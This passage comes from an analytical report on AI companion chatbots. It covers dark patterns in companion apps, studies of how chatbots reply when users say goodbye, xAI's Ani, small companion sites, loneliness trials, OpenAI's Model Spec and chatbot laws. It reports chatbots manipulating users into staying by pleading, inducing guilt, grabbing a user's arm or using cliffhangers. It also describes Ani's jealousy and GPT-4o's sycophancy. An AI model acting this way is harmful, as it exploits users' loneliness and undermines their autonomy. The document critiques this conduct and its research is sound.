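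A fair test would start with every companion product launched in a given year, including those nobody wrote about. Researchers would record each product's stated purpose and any later change, then compare products of the same age to see which lasted longer. The 30 cases that Do and colleagues collected cannot be used for this because they include only products whose makers had disrupted users' relationships.

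## How widely companion apps sell intimacy now

Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT are well known partly because something went wrong with them, so they may not be typical. Two research groups have examined companion apps chosen mainly for their popularity. Both found that companies commonly use the user's relationship with the chatbot to sell extras or keep the user talking, although the apps differed a good deal.

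### Game mechanics in five popular apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) narrowed more than 130 apps to those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customize the character, then tested the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. All five already sold companionship, so the study shows how such apps sell it but not how many chatbots do.

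Following the same script on each app, one researcher opened an account, created a character, explored the free features, bought virtual currency and a subscription, and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Members of the team then studied the recordings.

They mainly looked for dark patterns, which they define as interface features that distort users' choices or information in ways that benefit the designer and disadvantage the user, whether or not the designer intended this. Of the 276 they found, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, 100 involved skewed choices, and 89 fitted neither group. They also counted places where an app presented its character as human, for example by giving it emotions or a job.

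| App | Information problems | Skewed choices | Human-like presentation | Sexualized content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 0 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 4 |

Replika had no sexualized content in this test, which fits its retreat from explicit material, but it had the most problems with information and choices. An app can evidently become less sexual and still pressure its users heavily.

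Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as more intimacy with the character. These three apps also give users virtual currency for their first visit each day. All five apps use virtual currency, which makes it harder for people to track their spending.

Some sales techniques depend on the character. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot tells users that it is saving memories of their conversations, then asks them to upgrade when they try to look at those memories. Linky sends dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off requires changing at least four settings on two screens.

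Rauh and colleagues argue that these game mechanics contradict the apps' claims to help people practice realistic social interaction or calm their anxiety. The argument is persuasive about social practice, because people don't become closer to a friend by collecting daily login bonuses. It is weaker about anxiety, since a person might find a conversation calming even if it earns points.

The counts call for some caution because an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern, and counting gives a trivial pattern the same weight as a serious one. Just over half of the skewed choices were lopsided displays, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, which are common in all kinds of freemium apps. The team did not test ordinary games or dating apps for comparison, so we cannot tell whether companion apps are worse. The researcher registered as a man looking for female characters,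 so users who register differently may see more or less sexualized content.

The researcher also told each character of plans to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the researcher to stay and said it would "miss you deeply". Replika's and Linky's characters asked why. HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, while Paradot produced only a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, but a much larger study has tested a similar situation.

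### What companions say when users leave

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations with chatbots, 200 on each of six apps. In each conversation, the model exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye. Two people judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

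The share of goodbyes that got a manipulative answer was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, although the abstract gives it as the share for all 1,200 goodbyes. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

In about a third of the manipulative answers, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded, demanded a reply or hinted at something the user would miss. In 50 cases, or 1 in 20 goodbyes on the five apps, the character acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by grabbing their arm.

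The researchers take Flourish's clean record as evidence that a company's aims shape these answers. But Flourish is only one app, and Chai's chatbot had the lowest share of the five even though its engineers openly tuned it for retention. The engineers had also found that the version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back a month later, so a company that pursues retention may have little use for replies that try to keep users from leaving.

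Some of the clinging may come from users, who write many of the characters on Talkie and Character.AI. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on those two apps and PolyBuzz, and a character written to be possessive will probably object when someone leaves. The audit is good evidence of how often people get such replies, but it cannot show that any company trained its model to give them.

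To test whether the answers work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six answers, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app or criticize it to others. The table shows results from both experiments.

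| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Would quit (out of 100) | Would criticize (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

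All five manipulative answers kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's claim that they raised engagement by "up to 14x" can only refer to the number of messages, which had a baseline near zero. Measured by time, the largest effect was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" answer worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

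Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained only a small part of the effect of "one more thing", about 6 or 7 seconds in the further experiment. In the first experiment, anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote back briefly and left. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. People repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters of these conversations, and were polite to the chatbot in 43%.

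The risk to a company depends on the tactic. Grabbing and pleading made people far more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, and more inclined to think its maker deserved to be sued. The "One more thing" cliffhanger kept people longest and did not significantly increase any of these reactions. Customer anger might therefore persuade a company to drop its clingiest messages, but it would not discourage cliffhangers. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they notice the manipulation. Noticing it gives users some protection, but this also gives companies a reason to make it harder to notice.

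The participants had only just met Jessie, so the experiments may understate how people respond to a companion they love. Guilt had no detectable effect on these participants. De Freitas has since proposed that a companion that seems hurt makes users want to look after it, and predicts that this will hold attached users more strongly, but the prediction has yet to be tested. The experiments also did not measure whether people returned the next day, which matters more to a company that sells subscriptions than 82 seconds does.

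### Ani, a flirtatious character from xAI

Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. Its chatbot, Grok, was a general-purpose assistant. On July 14, 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok, including Ani, an anime-style young woman who flirts with the user.

Conger reports in the New York Times article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* that users unlock more sexual content as they progress through levels of conversation with Ani. According to online guides, they earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. Users had steered Replika toward romance years before Luka charged for it, but xAI built flirting, and rewards for more of it, into Ani from the start. Smaller companies that allow such content usually leave users to create the characters.

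Sources differ on whether users had to pay for Ani. Musk announced the feature to SuperGrok subscribers, who paid $30 a month, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. But Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* says it was free in Grok's iPhone app. If so, Ani may have been more useful for attracting people to Grok than for selling subscriptions. SuperGrok's benefits now come with a $30 plan that also covers coding tools and the social network X, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), an announcement on xAI's renamed website.

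Ani has no obvious connection with understanding the universe. Musk justified it differently, saying that AI companions would strengthen people's real-world relationships and predicting that they would increase the birth rate. Rewarding long conversations with points works against those aims. One man told Conger that Ani swore at him and expressed jealousy after he said he was married and wanted to stop the intimate chats. Another user said that daily talks with Valentine, Ani's male counterpart, had made her happier and led her to start writing poetry again.

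The evidence of a commercial motive is stronger for xAI's companions than for Replika's paywall. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that xAI released the companions as part of a push to make Grok more popular. In meetings, Musk repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. A companion that keeps someone talking for three hours does very well by that measure. OpenAI, by contrast, has at least said that less time in ChatGPT can be a sign that the product worked.

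Two former employees claim that adult content makes up more than half of Grok's traffic. The Information first published their claim in June 2026, and Herald Business relayed it. The figure includes pictures and videos as well as roleplay, so it doesn't measure how many people came for Ani.

To use Grok's companions, people only had to enter a birth year that made them over 18. The app had a 13+ rating in Apple's store when the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested it. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk as unacceptable and criticized its age checks.

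### Small sites run by one or two people

A single programmer can now start a companion site in a few weeks. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) draws on interviews with four developers, who were unusually frank about their methods.

Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from his flat in Paris. It offers ready-made girlfriends, boyfriends and anime characters. Users get ten free messages a day and can then subscribe for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," he said. If someone stops writing for several days, his system sends them an email based on their last conversation. For example, the companion might say it misses them and ask about their annoying boss.

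Aggressive selling does not guarantee that people will pay. When the Bureau spoke to Seewa, he had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in subscription income. That is between four and eight subscribers, or 1% to 2% of users.

Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, gives users unlimited free messages but charges for longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with the same character. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife run a roleplay app, AICHIKI, from Romania and review flagged content themselves. Minh Luong built OpenCharacter by himself in London and let users connect their own AI models, including some without safety guardrails. He has since sold it to a buyer he did not name.

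Luong said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Most conversations were romantic or sexual roleplay. The users seemed young to him, but he collected no data on their ages. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed asked for no real proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. Some had popular characters themed around abuse or self-harm.

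Privacy is also poor. Campo's site told users that all conversations were encrypted and private, but he could read every one. Luong also read users' conversations and found what people were doing on his site "quite disturbing".

These developers have looked for customers among people leaving stricter platforms. When Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025, many teenagers pleaded for alternatives on Reddit. Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages and also promotes Seewa on the chat service Discord. Luong gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. Colley said of exploiting Character.AI's losses, "You'd be stupid not to, right?" He says most of his users are between 16 and 25.

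### How many users move to less careful sellers

A company that restricts its chatbot may send some customers to a seller with fewer safeguards. The pressures that made Character.AI act hardly apply to a site like Seewa, which has no large investors to reassure and too little money to be worth suing. Fancsiki told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that stronger age checks would only drive users away. But he had raised his app's minimum age from 13 to 16, so not all small developers ignore the problem.

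A restriction can still reduce harm if some people get around it. Suppose a platform closes to minors, a share m of them move to other sites, and those sites are r times as risky. The group's total risk falls as long as m × r is less than 1. If 10% move to sites that are five times as risky, the total risk halves, and the restriction would raise it only if more than 20% moved. The real total could be higher than this estimate, because the most attached children are probably the most likely to look for a replacement.

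There is no good measurement of m. The developers say users came to them from Character.AI, but they have an interest in sounding successful and did not break down their users by source. The Reddit threads show that some teenagers wanted an alternative, but not how many found one.

Luong says that OpenCharacter has 100,000 users. Even if all of them were American minors who had left Character.AI, they would account for less than 5% of the 2.1 million accounts that Character.AI identified as belonging to minors. But there are dozens of such sites, as well as larger uncensored ones. The Replika case also suggests that few users may move to any one rival. Soulmate attracted some of Replika's users after Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, but it had only a few thousand active users in all, while Replika reported 250,000 subscribers that spring.

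The overall market is large. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that put visits from the UK at 46 million to 91 million a month. But one person can make many visits, and a monthly total cannot show whether people moved from other apps. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same people across several apps before and after a restriction.

### The argument that companions exploit loneliness

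Muldoon and Parke call the relationship these products offer "cruel companionship". They adapt the term from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. They see loneliness as a social problem that has worsened as public investment in mental health services and community life has declined. Companies then sell lonely people a private remedy. They cite Replika advertisements that they say targeted lonely men and people who had suffered childhood trauma.

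They describe three ways in which companionship becomes cruel. Constant affirmation leads users to rely on the chatbot to manage their feelings, so they find it hard to stop using it. Power is unequal, since only the user can be hurt and the company can change the companion whenever it likes. Finally, an undemanding companion can replace human relationships, and users may stop developing the skills to form new ones.

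The histories of Replika and GPT-4o strongly support the point about power. The argument about dependence is harder to judge. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 for each hour of use. At that rate, an extra hour earns very little and may cost more than that in computing. A subscriber who talks for ten minutes a day pays as much as one who talks for four hours. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has a stronger reason to keep people subscribed than to keep them talking for hours, although dependence could help with both.

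Muldoon and Parke limit their argument to adults and say it does not describe every user. Their theory is about incentives, and it takes experiments to test whether companions leave people lonelier.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one helped more than watching YouTube videos or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard mattered most. The benefit lasted through a week of daily use but did not build up across sessions. A product like that can bring lonely people back every day even if no one intends to prolong their loneliness.

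Longer trials have had mixed results. The table shows two that De Freitas reviews, along with the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 people | 21 days | Daily word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Versions that sought a relationship more or less strongly | No discernible benefit to psychological or social health |
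| College students | 6 weeks | No app | Less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university |

The six-week trial has the best result, but it tested a wellness companion, which may behave quite differently from a romantic one. Its control group also received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from having a new daily activity. In the 21-day trial, where the control group played word games every day, the companion had no advantage. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive.

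In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion chatbot. The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had briefly met in person first and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Many lonely people also have no such peer to text.

For a few users, the benefits may be much greater than an average can show. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. We cannot know what would have happened to them without Replika, but dismissing their accounts would be a mistake.

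The evidence that companions replace human relationships is weaker than the evidence that they provide short-term relief. De Freitas considers a four-week trial and a 12-month panel survey the strongest studies to raise this concern. Neither had a comparison group that did something without AI, so they cannot separate the effect of a companion from the effects of other changes in people's lives.

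## Measures meant to hold a chatbot to its stated purpose

Companies and governments have acted without waiting for better evidence on loneliness. To judge a measure, it helps to ask what behavior it specifies, who can change it, who checks compliance, and whether anyone has shown that it works.

The measures below are voluntary, so the company that adopts one can also weaken or drop it.

| Company measure | What it fixes | Who can check |
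|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification | How the model should behave | The company, and outsiders if it publishes its tests |
| Release tests | The minimum standard for a new model | The company |
| Welfare measures | What counts as a better version | The company, sometimes with academics |
| Notice before changes | When users find out | Users |
| Legacy access | One old version, for some users | Users, in part |
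| Retirement commitments | What happens to a withdrawn model | Mostly the company |

### Behavior specifications

OpenAI's behavior specification, the Model Spec, ranks its rules by authority. Nobody can switch off a "root" rule from inside a conversation, whether they are a user, a business that builds an app on OpenAI's models, or an OpenAI employee who edits the system prompt.

The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on October 27 has two root rules that matter for companionship. "Respect real-world ties" forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The document also says the model "may not proactively escalate emotional closeness", for example by starting to flirt. In one example, a user mentions feeling a little lonely. The approved reply offers to talk, while in the rejected one the chatbot says it wishes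 it could hold the user and calls them special. Ani, xAI's flirtatious character, would break the rule against escalating closeness in most conversations.

The "No other objectives" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell" for the company. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the rule also commits the company to optimize replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the company decides which time in ChatGPT benefits the user.

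A rule about the model's goals also does not cover much of what went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI can release a version because people come back to it, even if the model itself has no aim of bringing them back. The commitment about optimization covers OpenAI's own choices, but outsiders cannot tell from talking to ChatGPT whether OpenAI is keeping it.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can comment but has no vote. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, objected that whoever holds the top level of authority can change the other rules. OpenAI says that when training produces behavior that conflicts with the document, it may correct either one. Publication limits this freedom somewhat, because anyone can compare two versions and notice if a rule about flirting has been removed.

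OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product. Prices, notifications and the choice of which models to offer are therefore largely outside it, so OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without changing the document.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well six OpenAI models follow the company's Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded every reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a reply complied if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-4o had the lowest compliance rate, at 72%, and GPT-5 Thinking had the highest, at 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

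The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, but its size is uncertain because OpenAI had revised the rules since it trained the older models, and the top-scoring model was grading itself. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to judge how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one on real-world ties. A short exchange is also a poor test of a relationship that develops over months. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations, and other researchers can do the same because OpenAI has released the tests.

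### Release tests and measures of welfare

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised that behavior problems could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later announced that standard safety tests for future models would include emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These percentages don't show how many undesired replies remain. The tests would be easier to trust if OpenAI announced beforehand what score would block a release.

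A company can lose users when its chatbot passes such tests. The technology newsletter Platformer reports that people used ChatGPT less after OpenAI made it less sycophantic, and that the company spent much of late 2025 looking for ways to raise engagement without bringing back the flattery. So the staff who run the tests will sometimes have to recommend a version that does worse on the company's main measure of success.

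One remedy is to measure users' welfare in the same A/B tests that measure retention, and to require each version to do well on both. OpenAI's model behavior team promised something similar in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post on the blog Reservoir Samples. It planned to evaluate its models' emotional impact and use the results in the Model Spec. Luka was already giving Replika's users loneliness questionnaires in 2020.

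The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose users rate their loneliness from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about this many answers for each version:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / d)²

Reliably detecting a difference of 1 point requires about 6,300 answers per version. If only 5% of users respond, each version needs about 125,000 users, which is easy for ChatGPT. Seewa, the one-man companion site, has about 400 users. Even if all of them answered, it could reliably detect only a difference of 5.6 points or more. Small companies would have to pool their data or rely on other people's research.

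The company would also have to contact people who had stopped using the chatbot. Some will have left because it upset them and others because they no longer needed it, but both count as failures in retention figures.

### Notice, legacy access and retirement

Users can easily tell whether a company warned them. In August 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said users would get plenty of notice if GPT-4o were ever retired. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026, it promised always to be clear about "what's changing and when", and gave users two weeks' notice. Two weeks is enough time to save conversations, but perhaps not to rebuild a way of working or get used to losing a companion.

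Notice works best for changes a company knows it is making. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was subtle and did not realize how much more flattering the model had become. A company can announce such a change only if its tests detect it first.

Legacy access keeps more of a chatbot unchanged than notice does. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, it lessened the imagined loss of a companion but did not eliminate it. However, legacy access usually preserves only the model. The company can still change the system prompt, the filters and the memory, or send some messages to another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

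A company may promise still less about the models it retires. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back later, but the commitment does not entitle anyone to use the model in the meantime, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the files still exist.

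*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own replacements just before GPT-4o's retirement. A home-made version may lack ChatGPT's safeguards, such as the switch to a different model in sensitive conversations. A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons should therefore expect some of its most determined users to end up with something less safe.

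### When a well-loved version harms some of its users

A company that promises both to keep old models available and to apply strict safety tests will eventually have a model that fails the tests but that users want to keep. Deciding whether to retire it is no easier when few users remain, because those users are unlikely to be typical.

Suppose an old model has a million users, of whom 10,000 (1%) are at high risk of becoming dependent on it and should worry the company most. When a new model appears, 90% of the ordinary users switch to it, but only 10% of the high-risk users do. The old model now has 99,000 ordinary users and 9,000 high-risk ones, so the high-risk share has risen from 1% to 8.3%.

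The same figures are also a reason for caution about closing the model, because a sudden closure is likely to hurt those 9,000 people most. If they would be in danger either way, the company needs to know which danger is greater, and it cannot learn that from the number of people who still use the model.

If old models must pass the same safety tests as new ones, and the tests get stricter every year, every old model will eventually fail. A better rule might separate a companion's manner from its handling of emergencies. The company would leave the tone alone for as long as it offered the model, but could improve the response to a suicidal user at any time, and would say so in advance. This rule would not help if the warmth itself was making users dependent. The company would then have to choose between keeping the warmth and reducing the dependence, and a gradual withdrawal with help for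 users would be kinder than an abrupt one.

### American companion chatbot laws

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 American states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 but names the same 11. It adds that Hawaii's governor had a bill awaiting signature and that Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

New York's law came into force first, as Rijo notes, followed by California's SB 243. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) dates the next two, in Oregon and Washington, to March 2026.

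| State law | In force | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Crisis protocol; reminders every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Published crisis protocol; break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content for known minors | Injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
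| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure; crisis protocol; limits on manipulating minors | Private lawsuits |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure; crisis protocol; safeguards for minors | Private lawsuits; $1,000 per violation |

Idaho's and Nebraska's laws take effect on July 1, 2027, according to a list kept by WashU Law. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's. Tennessee's law on AI and mental health took effect on July 1, 2026.

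The right to sue may have more effect than the individual duties. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies of significantly more litigation, and Orrick mentions possible class actions. If a company failed to send a required reminder to 10,000 minors in California, claims at $1,000 each would come to $10 million. But California's law lets people sue only if they have suffered an actual injury, and it would be hard to show that a missing reminder had injured anyone.

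The reminders look weak. A teenager who used Character.AI for the average time Sacra reports would rarely be on it long enough to see a three-hour reminder. According to MultiState, some states require hourly reminders for minors, which that teenager would see once a day. Many adults who are attached to a chatbot also already know that they are talking to software. Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika her husband, told Axios that people like her are "lonely, not stupid". The crisis protocols seem more promising, because some chatbots have missed clear signs of danger.

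From July 1, 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what their protocols are. The reports need not mention engagement, price changes or changes in how the chatbot behaves. An earlier draft included regular audits by outside firms, with published summaries, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, but the enacted law does not. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the final version "basically a Nothing Burger". The privacy group EPIC notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, with more substantial limits.

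California returned to the subject in 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* analyzes a bill that would tighten the rules on sexual content and minors. Legislators passed several measures that year that their authors hoped would set standards for other states, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026). MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported on September 10 that Governor Newsom had enacted 13 child-safety bills, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots.

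Washington's law deals most directly with commercial pressure. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a law firm's summary of the "manipulative engagement techniques" that the law restricts for minors. They include building romantic bonds and asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The law would probably restrict selling a teenager a ring for a companion that seems hurt without one, but it would not restrict selling the same ring to a lonely adult. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists bans on simulated romance with children among the common features of such laws.

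This focus on children is politically understandable, but it leaves a gap in protections for adults. Kimberly Russell, a lawyer who works on AI harms, told Axios that adults are also becoming dependent on these products and losing touch with people who could support them.

### China's draft rules on humanlike chatbots

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on humanlike chatbots in December 2025. The rules covered adults as well as children. They would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and warn them before closing a service. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have needed a security assessment.

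The draft would also bar companies from designing such services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent. This comes closer than the American laws to regulating a companion's purpose, but it rules out some purposes without requiring a company to keep its original one. It would also be hard to enforce against a company that never writes the forbidden goal down. A regulator could infer the goal from features such as Ani's points for long conversations, and from A/B tests if it could see them.

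### Purpose limitation in European data law

The name of the "purpose limitation" rule in the EU's GDPR suggests a way to hold a chatbot to its stated purpose. The rule requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. National authorities enforce the rule and can impose the same maximum fine that Luka faced in Italy.

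The rule covers what a company does with data, not the character of the product. Suppose a user tells a companion about her divorce so that it can reply sensibly. If the company later sells that information to an advertiser, it has probably broken the rule. If the company instead makes the companion flirtatious, it may still be using her messages to generate replies, which is why she shared them. The companion can therefore change from a friend to a suitor without any change in the stated purpose of the data processing.

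Data law can still indirectly affect a change in a chatbot's purpose. Information about a person's sex life gets extra protection and usually requires explicit consent, so a company that turns a friend into an erotic partner may need permission it didn't need before. Using old conversations to train a more engaging model might also be incompatible with the reason people shared them. Italy's second Replika investigation concerns how Luka trained its model. In the first Italian case, however, the fine was for privacy failings, not for making Replika a romantic partner.

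### Whether any law requires a company to keep its stated purpose

None of the state companion chatbot laws appears to hold a chatbot to its stated purpose. If SB 243 had been in force in 2020, Luka could still have started selling romance to adults, removed it without warning three years later and restored it for customers who had joined earlier, as long as it had a crisis protocol and took the required steps for minors.

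EU consumer law offers more protection than the companion laws do. A 2019 directive on digital content and services lets a company change a service beyond routine maintenance only if the contract gives a valid reason, the company tells the customer clearly, and the customer pays nothing extra for the change. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the customer must get reasonable notice and can usually cancel without charge within 30 days. The customer loses that right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and it still works as promised. A refund does little for someone who has lost a companion, but the threat of many cancellations might make a company more careful.

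In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices, which might include advertising a companion as a way to reduce loneliness while designing it to do something else. The company could comply by changing only the advertisement. A closer precedent is the FTC's 2004 action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for applying a new privacy policy to information it had collected under an older, stricter one. By analogy, a company should not change a chatbot's purpose for existing users without asking them. But that case was about data, and no court has to extend it to a chatbot's personality.

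The FTC's September 2025 inquiry into seven companies cannot fill this gap by itself because it is a study, which imposes no penalties and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But the agency could learn from the companies' answers whether any of the seven changed its companion to make money, and could then open a separate case.

Medical device law comes closest to tying a product to its purpose. A maker has to state what its device is for, and in the United States a major change to that use generally requires a new FDA review. But Woebot's history suggests that the system is expensive and that a company can avoid it by not calling its product a treatment. As a result, these rules apply mainly to companies that choose a medical purpose.

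### Who pays for the companion

Rules that hold a chatbot to its stated purpose work against the company's incentives unless its income also depends on serving that purpose. Advertising is the hardest case. OpenAI states in its advertising principles, quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that this promise will be hard to keep and to measure, since even a small rise in engagement can be worth a great deal to an advertising business. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to bring in advertising revenue.

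Another of OpenAI's principles, that advertisements will not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health, may help more. If OpenAI applies this strictly, a long conversation about loneliness earns no advertising money and still costs money to run. The company would then have little direct reason to prolong it, although it might still want the user to return later to discuss something that can carry advertisements.

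A company that charges a flat subscription fee earns more when fewer people leave. If a subscription costs $10 a month and 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $100. If the company cuts departures to 8% a month, the average rises to 12.5 months and $125. The company earns the same whether people stay because the companion is good for them or because they feel guilty about abandoning it, and it earns less if it helps them make friends and cancel.

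A health system can pay for a result instead. German doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps since 2020, with public insurers paying. The maker must show that the app benefits patients, although it can get a temporary listing while it gathers evidence. If an insurer paid a fixed $100 for a twelve-week course, the maker would gain nothing by making a patient dependent on the app. But it might provide as little as possible, so the insurer would also have to check quality. This model suits treatment for a defined problem better than open-ended friendship.

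Public agencies have paid for companionship as well. New York State's Office for the Aging has given some older residents ElliQ, a companion robot that reminds people to take medication, exercise and contact others. The robot's purpose is fairly clear, and its users do not have to be persuaded to subscribe. Even so, its maker told Axios that users average 50 interactions a day, which is a measure of use rather than of loneliness. An agency that wants the robot judged by a different measure has to write that measure into the contract.

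Nonprofit and public benefit structures have a disappointing record so far. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released its most flattering update. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, whose directors could weigh a public mission against profit, and it still turned from Pi to business customers. Both had very broad missions, which gave their boards little guidance on a chatbot's tone. A nonprofit founded specifically to relieve loneliness, with a duty to publish how its users were doing, would have a clearer standard. It would still have to pay for computing, and there is no good example of such a nonprofit running a popular companion chatbot.

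### Letting purposes change

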